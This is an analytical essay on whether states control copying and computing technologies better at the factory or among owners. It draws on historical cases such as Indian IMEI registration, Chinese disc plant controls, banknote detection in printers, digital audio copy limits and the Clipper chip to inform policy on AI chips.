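# Controlling information technology at the factory or in use: the historical record and AI chips

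## Control at the factory and control in use

Governments have often tried to limit machines that copy, record, transmit or compute. They can act on the firms that make or supply the machines, for example by licensing disc plants, refusing export permits for computers, or getting printer makers to build in software that recognizes banknotes. Or they can act on the people who already own the machines, as the United States did when it required a license from every user of citizens' band radio, a short-range two-way radio for the general public. A state that wants to limit compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, now has the same choice with AI chips. These are processors built for that work, and data centers usually install them by the thousand.

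A manufacturing chokepoint is a stage of production or supply that every unit must pass through and only a few firms run, so a rule on those firms reaches all new units. The installed base is all the units of a device already sold and in use. Installed-base control is a rule that a state enforces on the owners and users of those units, through registration, inspection, detection or disconnection. A factory rule needs few inspectors but works slowly, because it doesn't cover older devices. A rule on owners can apply to every device at once, but it costs more to enforce as the number of owners grows.

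### A phone from factory to owner

A mobile phone in India passes through every point where a state can control it. Each handset has a serial number, the International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), which a network can read when the phone connects. The Indian government based a set of controls on this number in rules it issued in November 2024 and later amended.

According to the Department of Telecom's *Telecom Cyber Security*, a firm that makes phones in India must register each IMEI with the central government before the first sale. An importer must register the number before the phone enters the country, even if the phone is only for testing or research. Together, these duties cover every lawful new phone, and both fall on businesses that the state can list and visit.

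Sellers are harder to reach, since anyone can sell a used phone. The law firm AZB & Partners (2025) describes amendments that create a government database of tampered and restricted IMEIs. Anyone selling or buying a used phone must pay to check the database before the sale. To combat cloned handsets, the amendments also let the government forbid makers and importers from giving new phones IMEIs already in use on Indian networks. Resale is one common route for diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold device to a buyer or country that the rules forbid. One proposed answer to the diversion of AI chips is location verification, which means any method of checking that a chip is still where its buyer said it would be.

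A phone still needs a network after it is sold. The Indian government can order an operator to suspend or permanently disconnect a user's telecommunication identifier, such as a phone number. The user normally has seven days to answer a notice, but the government can order an immediate suspension if it judges this necessary in the public interest. Owners can also ask to have a stolen handset blocked, after filing a police report, getting a replacement SIM card and waiting 24 hours for text messages to start working on it, according to IANS's *IMEI tampering punishable by up to three years jail time* (2026). Russia is going further, with a national IMEI database that starts work in March 2027 and limits on service for unregistered devices from April, according to RBC's *Правительство утвердило правила регистрации всех смартфонов* (2026).

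The remaining person to control is the owner. IANS reports that changing an IMEI, or knowingly possessing a phone with a changed one, is punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 5 million rupees, or both. To enforce this directly, the police have to find individual altered phones among all the phones in the country.

How well a state does at any of these points depends on five properties of the device. Unit cost is the price of the smallest unit that gives a user the capability the state wants to limit, which for phones is the price of one cheap handset. Detectability is how easily an outsider can find a device or its use from its size, signals, network traffic or power draw. Substitutability is how easily a user can get the same result from something the control does not cover, such as a messaging app on a laptop. Supplier dependence is how much a device needs its maker,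 a network or a utility to keep working after sale. Stock turnover is the rate at which new units replace or outnumber old ones, which determines how fast a factory rule spreads through the devices in use.

"Success" can also mean three different things. Coverage is the share of devices the rule reaches, compliance is the share of users who obey it, and effect is whether it reduced the harm it targeted. In the Indian case, these would be the share of phones with a registered number, the share of owners who do not alter the number, and the change in theft and fraud. A government can easily report coverage while knowing very little about effect.

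### Gatekeepers

Much of the theory behind factory rules comes from legal work on accountants and lawyers. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalize people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but could have prevented it. Reinier Kraakman, a law professor, used the term gatekeeper liability for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts can sink a fraudulent share offering. (The metaphor had a homelier start. *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* traces it to Kurt Lewin, who in 1947 applied it to the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the dinner table.)

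Kraakman set four conditions for compelling someone to act as a gatekeeper, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied to technology. In paraphrase:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the state could realistically impose on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. The would-be gatekeeper has too little private reason to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever else the market offers them.
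4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

A phone maker plausibly meets the second condition, since it loses little when a thief resells a handset and may even gain a sale. The third condition matters most. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, wrote that where misconduct is intentional, the result depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers. In March 2000 America Online withdrew a file-sharing program called Gnutella, a day after a company it had recently bought released it. Within a week, as Zittrain recounts, other programmers had reverse-engineered it and copycat versions were running. Withdrawing the program achieved nothing because software is so easy to copy. A hardware maker is in a better position, but only until someone not bound by the rule can build a good enough replacement.

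A company's power to police another also depends on which of them can more easily do without the other. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) contrasts an auditor with a large firm at the center of a market. An order from the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to hire an auditor to certify its privacy program. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could respond by hiring someone else. A dominant company has more power over the businesses that depend on it, because losing access to that company can ruin them. AI chip production is concentrated in a few firms, so chip makers are closer to the dominant company than to the auditor.

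The fourth condition fits devices less well. An accountant sees the client's books, whereas a phone maker sells through shops to strangers and doesn't learn what they do with their phones. Kraakman distinguished between whistleblowers, who report misconduct to the authorities; bouncers, who turn away customers that fail a simple test; and chaperones, who watch and influence a client over a long relationship. An exporter that checks a buyer's name against a list is a bouncer. A company that rents out AI chips in its own data center could be a chaperone. A firm that ships millions of cheap handsets can hardly fill any of these roles.

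Another approach for such firms, which Zittrain credits to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, is to change the technology itself so that the forbidden act becomes difficult for everybody. The maker then doesn't have to detect misconduct, but the limit also restricts honest users because it is in their devices too. Kraakman had treated the burden on innocent third parties as a separate factor, and Zittrain thought it was large for adaptable technologies, because nobody can list all their good uses in advance. He compared the approach to a rule requiring the manufacturer of a video recorder to remove the record button.

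*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) raises a more general objection. It argues that gatekeeper liability only supplements direct penalties on wrongdoers, so it is justified only where the combination deters at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to establish. The paper is about corporate fraud, but its argument also applies to devices. A factory rule that meets Kraakman's conditions could work. Whether it is better than a rule on owners depends on how long the factory rule takes to work and how much the owner rule costs, both of which can be roughly estimated.

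### How long a factory rule takes

A maker has little power over devices that have already left the factory. Zittrain points out that if Sony received evidence that someone was misusing a video recorder at home, it could do little by then. A maker can have more power if users still depend on it. The music-sharing company Napster ran a central service, which users lost when it shut down. Grokster distributed software that needed no central server, so people kept trading music with their copies after the company lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005 and closed.

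For a device that works without its maker, coverage grows only as new units replace old ones. Suppose the number of devices in use stays constant and owners replace a fraction r of them each year. After one year a share 1 − r of the stock dates from before the rule, after two years (1 − r)², and after t years (1 − r)^t. The share covered is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^t

With 10% replacement a year, this gives 41% after five years and 65% after ten.

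If the total stock also grows by a fraction g each year, the old devices shrink as before while the total rises by a factor of (1 + g)^t. The old share becomes ((1 − r)/(1 + g))^t, and growth can make a great difference:

| Yearly growth of the stock (r = 10%) | Covered after 5 years | Covered after 10 years | Years until half is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 65% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 54% | 79% | 4.5 |
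| 20% | 76% | 94% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 92% | 99% | 1.4 |

Growth reduces the old devices' share of the total but does not remove any of them. In every row of the table, about 590,000 of a million phones sold before the rule still work after five years. The last row is much better than the first if harm rises with the share of devices that are uncontrolled, but no better if a few thousand uncontrolled devices are enough to do the damage.

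The formula probably overstates the coverage of factory rules in other ways. It assumes that every new unit complies; if a fraction k does not, coverage falls to (1 − k) times the figures above and never passes 1 − k. It also treats r as fixed, but a restriction on new devices makes old ones more valuable, and owners may repair them rather than replace them. If replacement drops from 10% to 5% a year in a constant stock, coverage after ten years is 40% instead of 65%.

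American television provides a real case, though there the government wanted to add a capability to the device. In the 1950s most sets could receive only the very-high-frequency (VHF) channels, so stations on the newer ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band had small audiences and often went bankrupt. In 1962 Congress passed the All-Channel Television Receiver Law, which required new sets shipped across state lines after April 30, 1964 to receive both bands. The share of television homes with at least one UHF set rose from 9.6% in 1964 to 27.6% in 1966 and 54.9% in 1969, according to Webbink's *The Impact of UHF Promotion*. The share of homes without one therefore fell by about 13% a year on average, close to what the formula gives for 10% replacement and 3% growth, but the annual decline varied from 7% in the first year to 20% between 1966 and 1967. Counting homes also overstates the rule's effect,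 because a family that bought a new set and moved the old one to the bedroom counted as covered.

The law's effect was much weaker than its coverage. Viewer compliance was hardly a factor, because manufacturers had already complied. The number of commercial UHF stations rose from 88 in 1964 to 182 in 1970, but Webbink could not tell how much of the increase was due to the law and how much to a shortage of free VHF channels. The share of UHF stations making a profit fell from 57.3% in 1962 to 44.9% in 1968, partly because new stations tend to lose money at first. Viewers gained little variety, because the 131 commercial stations (UHF and VHF) added between 1960 and 1968 averaged less than one per local market. Webbink concluded that direct subsidies to UHF stations would have done more, at a lower real cost to society.

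### What it costs to police owners

A rule that owners must obey themselves works only if they expect some chance of getting caught. In 1997 the No Electronic Theft Act allowed US prosecutors to charge people who willfully shared copyrighted works over networks, even if they sought no profit. Zittrain writes that copying did not fall back to its earlier level without a matching increase in money or priority for enforcement.

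The arithmetic is simple. Let there be N owners, of whom inspectors visit n at random each year. A visit to someone who is breaking the rule uncovers the violation with probability d, and the fine is F. The expected yearly penalty for a violator is then (n/N) × d × F. Someone who gains b a year by breaking the rule, and who cares only about money, will obey once the expected penalty reaches b. The number of inspections this takes is

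n = N × b / (d × F)

Suppose a million owners could each gain $50 a year by breaking a rule, an inspection catches a violation half the time, and the fine is $1,000. For the expected fine to equal the gain, the state must inspect 10% of owners, or 100,000 people, each year. At $100 a visit, this costs $10 million a year, or $100 million with ten million owners. If ten factories make all the devices, visiting each one weekly takes 520 inspections a year, however many units they ship.

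Inspection budgets rarely grow as fast as sales. If the state still makes 100,000 inspections when there are ten million owners, the expected penalty drops from $50 to $5, and breaking the rule becomes profitable for most of these owners.

A bigger fine reduces the number of inspections the state needs, but only if owners can pay it. With a $10,000 fine, the state needs only 10,000 inspections for the million owners. India's maximum of 5 million rupees and three years in prison is an example of a heavy penalty. But for someone who has only $2,000, a $10,000 fine is effectively a $2,000 fine, and if all the owners are in that position, the state needs 50,000 inspections again. Kraakman makes the same point about employees who are too poor to pay damages, since personal liability gives them too little reason to take care. The state can imprison people who have no money, but prison is expensive.

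Owners also gain different amounts from breaking the rule, so most might obey while those responsible for most of the harm do not. With a $1,000 fine and a 50% detection rate, an owner who makes $5,000 a year from an altered phone would carry on even if inspected every year, because the expected penalty would be at most $500 a year. Kraakman's first condition describes this situation, which is the best argument for relying on a gatekeeper.

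The calculation changes again when a device identifies itself. A phone network can check the IMEI of every handset that connects, at almost no cost per check, so n/N is close to one without any visits. Disconnection can then replace the fine. The state again deals with a handful of firms, this time the network operators, and through them it reaches phones sold long before the rule. This works only if each handset reports its own IMEI. A cloned phone carries a valid IMEI copied from another handset, and it passes the check until someone notices the same number in two places.

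## Rules for the firms that make devices

Factory rules have ranged from very strict to voluntary. In 1996 China put inspectors inside its disc factories on every shift. Printer makers agreed to block the copying of banknotes although no law required it. The US Congress required a copy limit in digital music recorders, and the White House promoted an encryption chip that the police could read with a warrant. The number of devices each rule reached is fairly clear, but how much good the rules did is much less clear.

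### Optical disc plants

Making compact discs starts with a laser engraving the recording onto a master. A plant makes metal stampers from the master, fits them into a mould and presses plastic discs on an automated line. In the 1990s, pirates needed the same kind of production line as record companies, and a plant with a lawful business could press pirate copies after hours. Record companies therefore wanted governments to control the plants.

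There were many plants to control. IFPI's *Music Piracy Report 2000* (2000), from the international trade body for record companies, counted 660 known plants at the end of 1999, 75 more than a year earlier. By 2006 there were as many as 1,077, with at least 8,928 production lines, according to IIPA's *Estimated Optical Disc Production Capacity in 80 Countries/Territories* (2007), a survey by an alliance of American copyright industries. China had 92 of the plants and the United States 185. Estimates of their capacity were rough. For 2005, the alliance put world capacity at 29.6 billion discs, while a consultancy that record companies relied on put it at 60 billion.

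Disc production lines were expensive. *IFPI Formal Submission to Australian Parliament* (Grant, 1999) describes raids on five Hong Kong plants in April 1998, in which anti-corruption officers seized 41 CD lines, one DVD line and two mastering machines worth several million dollars each. The equipment was worth more than $83 million in total, or a little under $2 million a line. *Prodisc opens CD-R disc factory in China* (CDRinfo, 2003) reports that a Taiwanese firm's new plant for blank recordable discs in Ningbo cost $70 million for 30 lines, or $2.3 million a line.

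At these prices a seizure hurt, but pirates could bear the risk. Grant, then head of enforcement for the record companies, put the cost of pressing a disc as low as $0.90 and the retail value at around $15. IIPA generally assumed that a line could press 3.5 million discs a year. At that rate, a pirate who cleared only $1 a disc would earn back a $2 million line in about seven months. Pirates could also afford bribes. The people arrested in the Hong Kong raids included the head of the customs bureau for intelligence and investigation.

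#### Codes, licenses and closures

The industry's own tool was the Source Identification (SID) code, a mark that shows which plant mastered or pressed a disc. Plants put one code on the master and another on the mould, so every disc carries both. An investigator who buys a pirate disc at a market can use the codes to trace it to a factory, though they don't prevent copying. Some governments added licensing. Hong Kong required a manufacturer to have a license for the premises where it pressed discs, and assigned each licensee a code. Bulgaria also adopted plant rules, and by mid-2000 Malaysia, India, Thailand and Macau were preparing them.

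The biggest test of plant controls took place in China. In 1994 the US Trade Representative complained about 26 Chinese factories that pressed 75 million pirate discs a year and exported about 70 million of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Agreements*. The factories were not hard to find, but the Congressional Record (1996), which gives a total of 29, notes that several had financial ties to politicians and that the government or the army owned others in whole or in part.

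China closed seven plants around the time it signed an agreement with the United States in early 1995 (Enforcement and Compliance, *People's Republic Of China Intellectual Property Rights Memorandum Of Understanding*, 1995). The Independent (1996) reported that several big offenders reopened a few months later. By April 1996 the USTR estimated that about 34 factories were mass-producing pirate discs for export, and soon afterwards it threatened sanctions on $2 billion of Chinese goods.

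China's response that June was much more thorough. It had by then closed 15 factories, and this time officials revoked their permits and business licenses, destroyed the moulds and disposed of the other equipment. For the factories that stayed open, Enforcement and Compliance's *People's Republic Of China Implementation Of The 1995 Intellectual Property Rights Agreement* (1996) lists these measures:

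- Inspectors would be present on every shift, 24 hours a day, on three-month assignments. They would look for SID codes on the moulds, audit the press runs and watch for illegal runs outside normal hours.
- Before pressing a foreign title, a plant had to have the license checked with the relevant American trade association.
- Any disc on sale without a SID code was illegal in itself, and officials could seize it at once.

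The last measure made a missing code as useful to an inspector as a genuine one. It also gave shops a reason to refuse unmarked discs, as long as someone inspected the shops.

China also tried to control the supply of disc-making machines. The *Circular on Further Enhancing Administration Over CD Reproduction* (1996), issued jointly by the Propaganda Department of the CPC Central Committee and six other agencies, stopped approvals for new disc makers and told customs to hold any disc-making equipment that arrived without a permit. According to the circular, some local authorities had been approving new plants on their own, despite an earlier ban. Most of the machine makers were in the European Union or the United States, and Grant complained that they sold aggressively, regardless of what buyers would do with the machines. The acting USTR, Charlene Barshefsky, called in the ambassadors of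 Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Sweden to ask for help stopping shipments that broke Chinese law. The machine makers may have been a better chokepoint than the plants. But a permit system run by the importing country could work only where that country wanted it to, and pirates could still buy production lines for use in other countries.

#### How many plants, and how much piracy

CDRinfo's *Philips announces program for SID code* puts adoption of the SID code at over 80% of the world's CD plants. That figure overstates the code's coverage of pirated discs, because plants that pressed illegally had the most reason not to adopt it, and nobody could count the underground ones. Pirates also removed codes. Reuters' *CHINA* (2007), which covers a police seizure of 1.8 million fake discs at a factory in Guangzhou, shows a disc with its identification code missing.

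The US International Trade Commission reported that American consular officials who visited factories in Guangdong confirmed that plants had closed but raised doubts about the monitoring of production (USITC 1996). The USTR later counted 39 factories and production facilities that China had shut since September 1996, 29 of them in Guangdong, and more than 250 arrests. With the 15 earlier closures, that makes 54, well above the 34 or so factories that American officials had known about that April, which suggests that many others had been underground.

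Pirate exports fell sharply. By 2000 the USTR judged that China had "virtually shut down" the illegal production and export of music and video discs. IIPA, whose members had good reason to keep complaining, agreed that China had largely stopped exporting pirate products. The plant controls therefore worked against the exports that had led the United States to negotiate.

They did much less for the Chinese market. IIPA estimated that pirated copies rose from 56% of music sales in 1998 to 90% in 1999. A video game trade association told Congress that pirate imports from places such as Hong Kong and Taiwan had offset many of the gains from closing Chinese plants. Grant saw the same pattern in Europe. Bulgaria had ended significant pirate production by 1999, but production had moved to countries more willing to let plants operate. A year later, IFPI named Ukraine as the greatest threat to lawful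 music markets in Europe.

Closing plants in one country could do little while other countries had so much spare capacity. In 2000, Taiwan's plants could press an estimated 3.9 billion discs a year, while lawful domestic demand was 190 million. Hong Kong's could press 2.8 billion, against demand of 140 million. IIPA acknowledged that much of the surplus went to lawful foreign orders, but a small part of it was enough to supply pirates across Asia. Some syndicates also moved production closer to their customers. In 1999, raids in Paraguay uncovered two underground plants with Hong Kong backers that could press about 50 million discs a year.

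#### Burners and downloads

By then pirates had begun to make copies without pressing plants. In 1995 Hewlett-Packard released a disc recorder for computers at $995, according to the Computer History Museum's *1995*. Stereophile's *CD Recorders Getting Cheaper, More Plentiful* later reported models from $300. The blank discs came from lawful factories, and no one could tell from a blank disc what its buyer would record on it.

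Estimates of the worldwide trade in pirate music discs show how fast burning caught up. The 2004 figures, and the growth rates used to calculate the 2003 figures, are from IFPI's *The Recording Industry 2005 Commercial Piracy Report* (2005). The last row is from IFPI's *The Recording Industry 2006 Piracy Report* (2006).

| Year | Pressed pirate discs | Burned pirate discs |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 450 million | at least 60 million |
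| 2003 | about 600 million | about 530 million |
| 2004 | 575 million | 560 million |
| 2005 | less than half of 1.2 billion | more than half of 1.2 billion |

Record companies had an interest in reporting large numbers, and the 1999 figure for burned discs was a first attempt at an estimate, so the growth may be exaggerated. Even so, burning grew from a small part of the trade to half of it in five years.

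A raid in Spain in April 2004 shows how well burners could replace a factory. Police found a gang with 82 burners that together could copy 720 discs an hour. At that rate, the gang could match the output of a 3.5-million-disc pressing line by working 16 hours a day for 300 days. At $300 each, the burners would have cost about $25,000, roughly one-eightieth the price of a line. The operation could fit in an office and move at short notice. Police seized 28,350 burners in 2004 and 40,000 in 2005, but a pirate could replace one for a few hundred dollars.

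IIPA linked the rise of burning to better regulation of factories, writing that burning had nearly become the biggest threat in physical piracy. The figures don't show whether regulation caused the shift. Burners were getting cheaper, and pirates in Latin America and southern Europe, who relied mainly on burned discs, would probably have bought them whatever the rules. Pressed discs still predominated in Asia and Russia. At most, the plant rules stopped pressed piracy from growing worldwide. It fell by 4% in 2004, and IFPI attributed part of that fall to a slight decline in China.

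Downloads then made discs unnecessary, so pirated music no longer had to pass through a disc plant. IFPI estimated that people illegally swapped or downloaded almost 20 billion songs in 2005. At 14 songs to a disc, that is equivalent to 1.4 billion discs, more than the entire trade in pirate discs.

### Banknote detection in printers and software

Central banks had a similar problem with cheap copying equipment, but its makers were much more willing to help. In the 1990s color copiers, scanners and inkjet printers became good enough to produce passable banknotes. *Advanced Copier & Printer Technology*, a US government page about threats to the currency, warned that such equipment took little expertise to use and was spreading to copy shops, offices and homes. A shopkeeper could usually spot an inkjet counterfeit fairly easily by examining it properly. The worry was that many people don't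 check their notes, and that anyone with a printer could try counterfeiting.

In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks, from 11 large economies, authorized work on a system to deter the use of personal computers to counterfeit money. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) developed it and named it the Counterfeit Deterrence System. CBCDG says it now has 36 members, including the European Central Bank.

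In this system, central banks print a machine-readable feature on their notes, and manufacturers build technology that recognizes it into their products. When someone tries to copy a protected note, the process stops and a message refers them to a website about the rules for reproducing money. *CDS* (2008), a confidential set of questions and answers that officials had evidently first drafted by 2003, explains that the aim was to raise "the cost, time, and visibility" of counterfeiting with a PC. The experts who chose the technology wanted something that central banks could easily add to many countries' notes and that the computer industry could adopt widely.

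No law required manufacturers to take part. *CDS* states that all the world's major inkjet printer makers were cooperating voluntarily and phasing the measures into their products. The central banks wanted the system in both hardware and software, so that it could stop a counterfeiter at the scanner, in the image editor or at the printer. Adobe confirmed in early 2004 that its Photoshop image editor included the technology. The central banks kept the other companies' names secret, so outsiders could not easily check how complete the coverage was.

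In Kraakman's terms, the makers had little private reason to prevent counterfeiting, but they also had little to lose by agreeing to do so. The group promised that customers would notice no difference in performance, and that the technology could not track what they did. Almost nobody who buys a printer wants to print banknotes, and those with a lawful reason, such as advertisers, could get official images from the central banks. When every large maker adopts the system, none of them loses customers to a rival that leaves it out.

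*CDS* reported that millions of protected devices were already in use and that the group expected tens of millions by the end of 2003. Older, unprotected printers still worked. If the total number of printers stayed constant, owners replaced a quarter of them each year, and every new one was protected, 58% would be protected after three years and 76% after five.

The notes also had to change. *CDS* gives the example of the new $20 bill, which the Federal Reserve issued in October 2003. Earlier designs remained legal tender, so a counterfeiter could put an older bill on the scanner. This weakens the system even if nine bills out of ten carry the feature, because a counterfeiter who knows about it can choose to copy one that doesn't.

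In official American figures, the share of counterfeits made digitally kept growing for a decade after tens of millions of protected devices had come into use. According to the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, digital methods accounted for less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in the country in 1995 and nearly 40% in 2002. By the 2013 fiscal year, about 60% of the counterfeit money recovered in the country came from inkjet or laser printers.

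This is weak evidence that the system failed. A share can rise because counterfeiters with printing presses produce less, and the number of people who owned a good color printer grew enormously over the same period. Many would-be counterfeiters may also have given up when the machine stopped, and the statistics don't count them. A better test would compare counterfeits of protected and unprotected notes of the same value, or counterfeiting in countries that adopted the feature at different times. The American figures do show that near-universal cooperation among printer makers was not enough to end counterfeiting on home equipment.

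### The Serial Copy Management System

Few companies made digital music recorders, too, but their customers bought the machines to copy music. Sony and other Japanese companies introduced digital audio tape in 1987. A copy of a CD on digital tape, or even a copy of that copy, sounded as good as the original, whereas each generation on an ordinary cassette added hiss. Record companies feared long chains of perfect copies. Songwriters and music publishers sued Sony in 1990, and the threat of further lawsuits discouraged manufacturers from selling the recorders in the United States.

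The two sides settled on a technical limit, the Serial Copy Management System, which Congress wrote into the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. A recorder with this system checks the information accompanying a digital audio signal to see whether someone claims copyright in the recording and whether the source is an original or a copy. If copyright is claimed, the recorder will copy an original and mark the result as a copy, but it will not copy a source that already has that mark.

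The owner of a CD could therefore make any number of digital copies, but nobody could make further digital copies from those. Suppose that everyone who has the recording makes copies for three friends. Without the limit, one CD leads to 3 copies in the first round, 9 in the second and 243 in the fifth, or 363 over all five rounds. With the limit, it leads to only 3. The compromise allowed most home taping and targeted the repeated copying that worried record companies.

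The Act prohibited anyone from making, importing or distributing a consumer digital audio recorder without this system or an equivalent. Makers and importers also had to pay a royalty of 2% of the wholesale price of each recorder, generally between $1 and $8, and 3% of the price of blank media. In return, the Act barred copyright suits over the making or sale of these recorders and over consumers' noncommercial use of them to copy music. Makers thus gained legal protection by accepting a limit that their customers would rather not have had.

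The rule covered nearly every device in its category. It applied to digital audio tape and to two formats that arrived in 1992, Sony's MiniDisc and Philips's Digital Compact Cassette. A few electronics companies made nearly all the machines, and each could add the circuit at little cost. The rule exempted professional equipment, but the more important gap turned out to be Congress's definition of a recorder, which included only devices whose recording function had the primary purpose of making digital audio copies for private use.

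A lawsuit over the Diamond Rio tested the rule. The Rio was a portable player from Diamond Multimedia that held about an hour of music as MP3 files, which users copied from a computer. The Recording Industry Association of America sued in 1998, arguing that the Rio was a digital audio recorder without the required system. In June 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Diamond.

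The court held that the Rio fell outside the Act because it could take music only from a computer's hard drive. The Act covered only devices that could reproduce a "digital musical recording", either directly or from a transmission, and it defined such a recording as an object that contained sounds and little else, such as a CD. A hard drive did not qualify because it also holds programs and other data. The court added that computers themselves were not digital audio recorders, since making music copies was not their primary purpose.

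The trial judge had worried that this reading would make the Act largely ineffective, because any recorder could avoid its rules if the music passed through a computer first. The appeals court accepted that this might happen but concluded that Congress had meant to leave computers out. It also saw little point in adding the copy limit to the Rio, because MP3 files on a hard drive did not carry the two pieces of information that the system checks, and the Rio could not pass its files on to another device.

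Computers had become the better copying machines anyway. The $300 burners that Stereophile described needed only a CD-ROM drive alongside them to copy from disc to disc. The Act did not require them to check whether the source was itself a copy, as stereo components that recorded CDs had to do. Buyers could compare the two in the same shop, and the computer burner could also store documents and photographs. IFPI cited a research firm's estimate of more than a billion illegal music downloads in 1999, the year of the ruling.

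The Act therefore covered almost all recorders but had very little effect on copying. The court was not to blame, because a ruling against Diamond would only have required the Rio to include a circuit with nothing to read, while computers went on copying as before. An effective rule would have had to limit computers, which people bought for hundreds of other purposes. It would also have needed a way to recognize music after software had stripped out the markers, which is technically much harder than reading them.

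### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip had the most concentrated supply of all, so if a state could control a technology just by controlling its makers, it should have been able to do so here. In April 1993 the White House announced the chip, which would encrypt phone calls to protect them from eavesdroppers but let the police listen with legal authority. The National Security Agency (NSA) specified what the chip would do. Mykotronx designed its logic, VLSI manufactured it, and Mykotronx then gave each chip a unique serial number and secret key. The only phone encryption device that ever used the chip came from AT&T, according to the Crypto Museum.

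The government kept access through what it called key escrow. It split each chip's secret key into two parts and stored them with two separate agencies. At the start of a call, the two devices set up a temporary key to encrypt the conversation. Each chip then sent its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with its secret key. The police could record the call and use a key common to all the chips to read the serial number. With legal authority, they could then obtain both parts of that chip's secret key, recover the temporary key and decrypt the conversation.

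No private buyer had to use the chip, so the government tried to create a market by buying first. Officials planned for AT&T to produce 9,000 devices for federal purchase by April 1993, at about $1,000 each, roughly half what the FBI was paying for its existing secure phones. AT&T had already launched a version in 1992 that the police could not read, which used the Data Encryption Standard, an older cipher without escrow. Crypto Museum notes that AT&T recalled those units when the government announced Clipper. The government thus got the leading supplier to replace them with devices that the police could read.

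Hardly anyone bought the device. Blaze's *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that the government was the only major customer, and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. AT&T eventually sold the division. Even if all 9,000 planned devices had gone into service, they would have covered less than 0.01% of the roughly 150 million American phone lines.

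In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, had also published a flaw that let a user get the encryption while defeating the government's access. By then buyers could do without the chip entirely, which was a more basic problem for the program. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* lists as one of the early objections that the chip required expensive hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software. PGP, a free program for encrypting email and files, had been available since 1991. Programmers released Nautilus and PGPfone, which did the same for voice calls, partly in response to Clipper. Buyers who preferred a commercial product could get one from abroad. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

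Even if the Clipper chip had sold well, the police would probably have gained little. American courts authorized 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, about three-quarters of them in drug investigations. The chip could help in these cases only if the suspect used it, and both Blaze and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, asked why criminals would choose encryption that the government had said it could decrypt. A careless suspect might have used whatever encryption came with the phone, so the program could have worked if Clipper had become standard equipment, but ordinary customers would have had to want it first.

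A few companies made most inkjet printers, a few made digital tape recorders, and one made Clipper phones, but the controls interfered with what buyers wanted to very different degrees. A printer that won't print banknotes still does everything almost all its owners bought it for. Digital tape recorders that wouldn't make copies of copies were worse at the job their owners bought them for, though they still made first copies. People pay for encryption to keep others out, and Clipper gave a key to the US government, which was among the parties some of them most wanted to exclude. They could also get a substitute without that drawback for free.

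The device's high price makes it a little less certain that key escrow caused its poor sales. Blaze blames both, and a $1,000 phone attachment might have failed without any government key. AT&T withdrew the earlier version too soon for its sales to provide a fair comparison. The wider policy of key escrow also met resistance unrelated to this device. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* attributes the policy's end to growing public knowledge of cryptography, constitutional challenges to encryption rules, conflict within the American government, and companies' fear of losing sales abroad. It finds little research on how much each cause mattered. It also cites Pednekar-Magal and Shields, who concluded in 2003 that the White House withdrew Clipper knowing that Congress would otherwise have ended it by law.

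## Factory-fitted limits after the device is sold

A limit that a maker builds into a device also has to keep working once the device is sold, when the owner can open the case, has unlimited time and may have good reason to remove the limit. Owners can defeat some limits only by changing the hardware of each device. For others, once somebody finds a weakness and publishes a program that exploits it, any owner can remove the limit by running the program.

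Discovery comes first, and it costs somebody D in time, skill and equipment. After that, each owner pays c to apply the discovery to one device. An owner may also lose services worth s, if the maker can recognize altered devices and cut them off. Someone who would gain v without the limit, and who cares only about money, will remove it if

v > c + s

D affects how long the limit lasts, but it no longer matters to owners once the discovery is public. Suppose a million owners would gain from removing the limit, by amounts spread evenly between nothing and $1,000. If the program is free and owners lose no services by using it, practically all of them come out ahead. If they lose $300 worth of online services, the number falls to 700,000. If each device also needs $600 of hardware work, it falls to 100,000.

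Instructions for altering hardware can spread as fast as a program, but each owner still has to do the work or pay a workshop. An owner with thousands of identical units might be willing to pay the full cost of working out how to alter them, which matters for proposed security features on AI chips.

### Scanners and cellular calls

Early cellular phones sent speech as analog radio, so anyone could listen to calls with a suitable scanner, a receiver that steps through frequencies and stops when it finds a signal. More than 22 brands of scanner could receive these calls before Congress acted in 1992, according to the House Committee on Commerce's *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1998* (1998). Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, to refuse approval to any scanner that could receive cellular calls or that a user could readily alter to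 do so. Makers and importers had to stop supplying such scanners by April 26, 1994.

The FCC's *Rules To Further Ensure That Scanning Receivers Do Not Receive Cellular Radio* (1999) confirms that the ban still let people sell and use approved scanners from before the deadline. Listening to cellular calls was illegal with a scanner of any age, but a person listening at home is very hard to catch.

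The new scanners were not much of an obstacle either. In February 1997 a House subcommittee watched a demonstration of how easily someone could alter one to pick up cellular calls. The limit had therefore lasted less than three years, and perhaps much less, since people knew about the weakness before the demonstration.

The FCC responded with stricter design rules, which took effect in October 1999. Makers had to put the tuning circuits out of reach and design each scanner so that tampering would probably break it. They also had to reduce cellular signals by at least 38 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of more than 6,000. The FCC kept circuit diagrams from the approval process confidential to keep people from using them to alter the sets. Once again, approved scanners already on the market stayed lawful.

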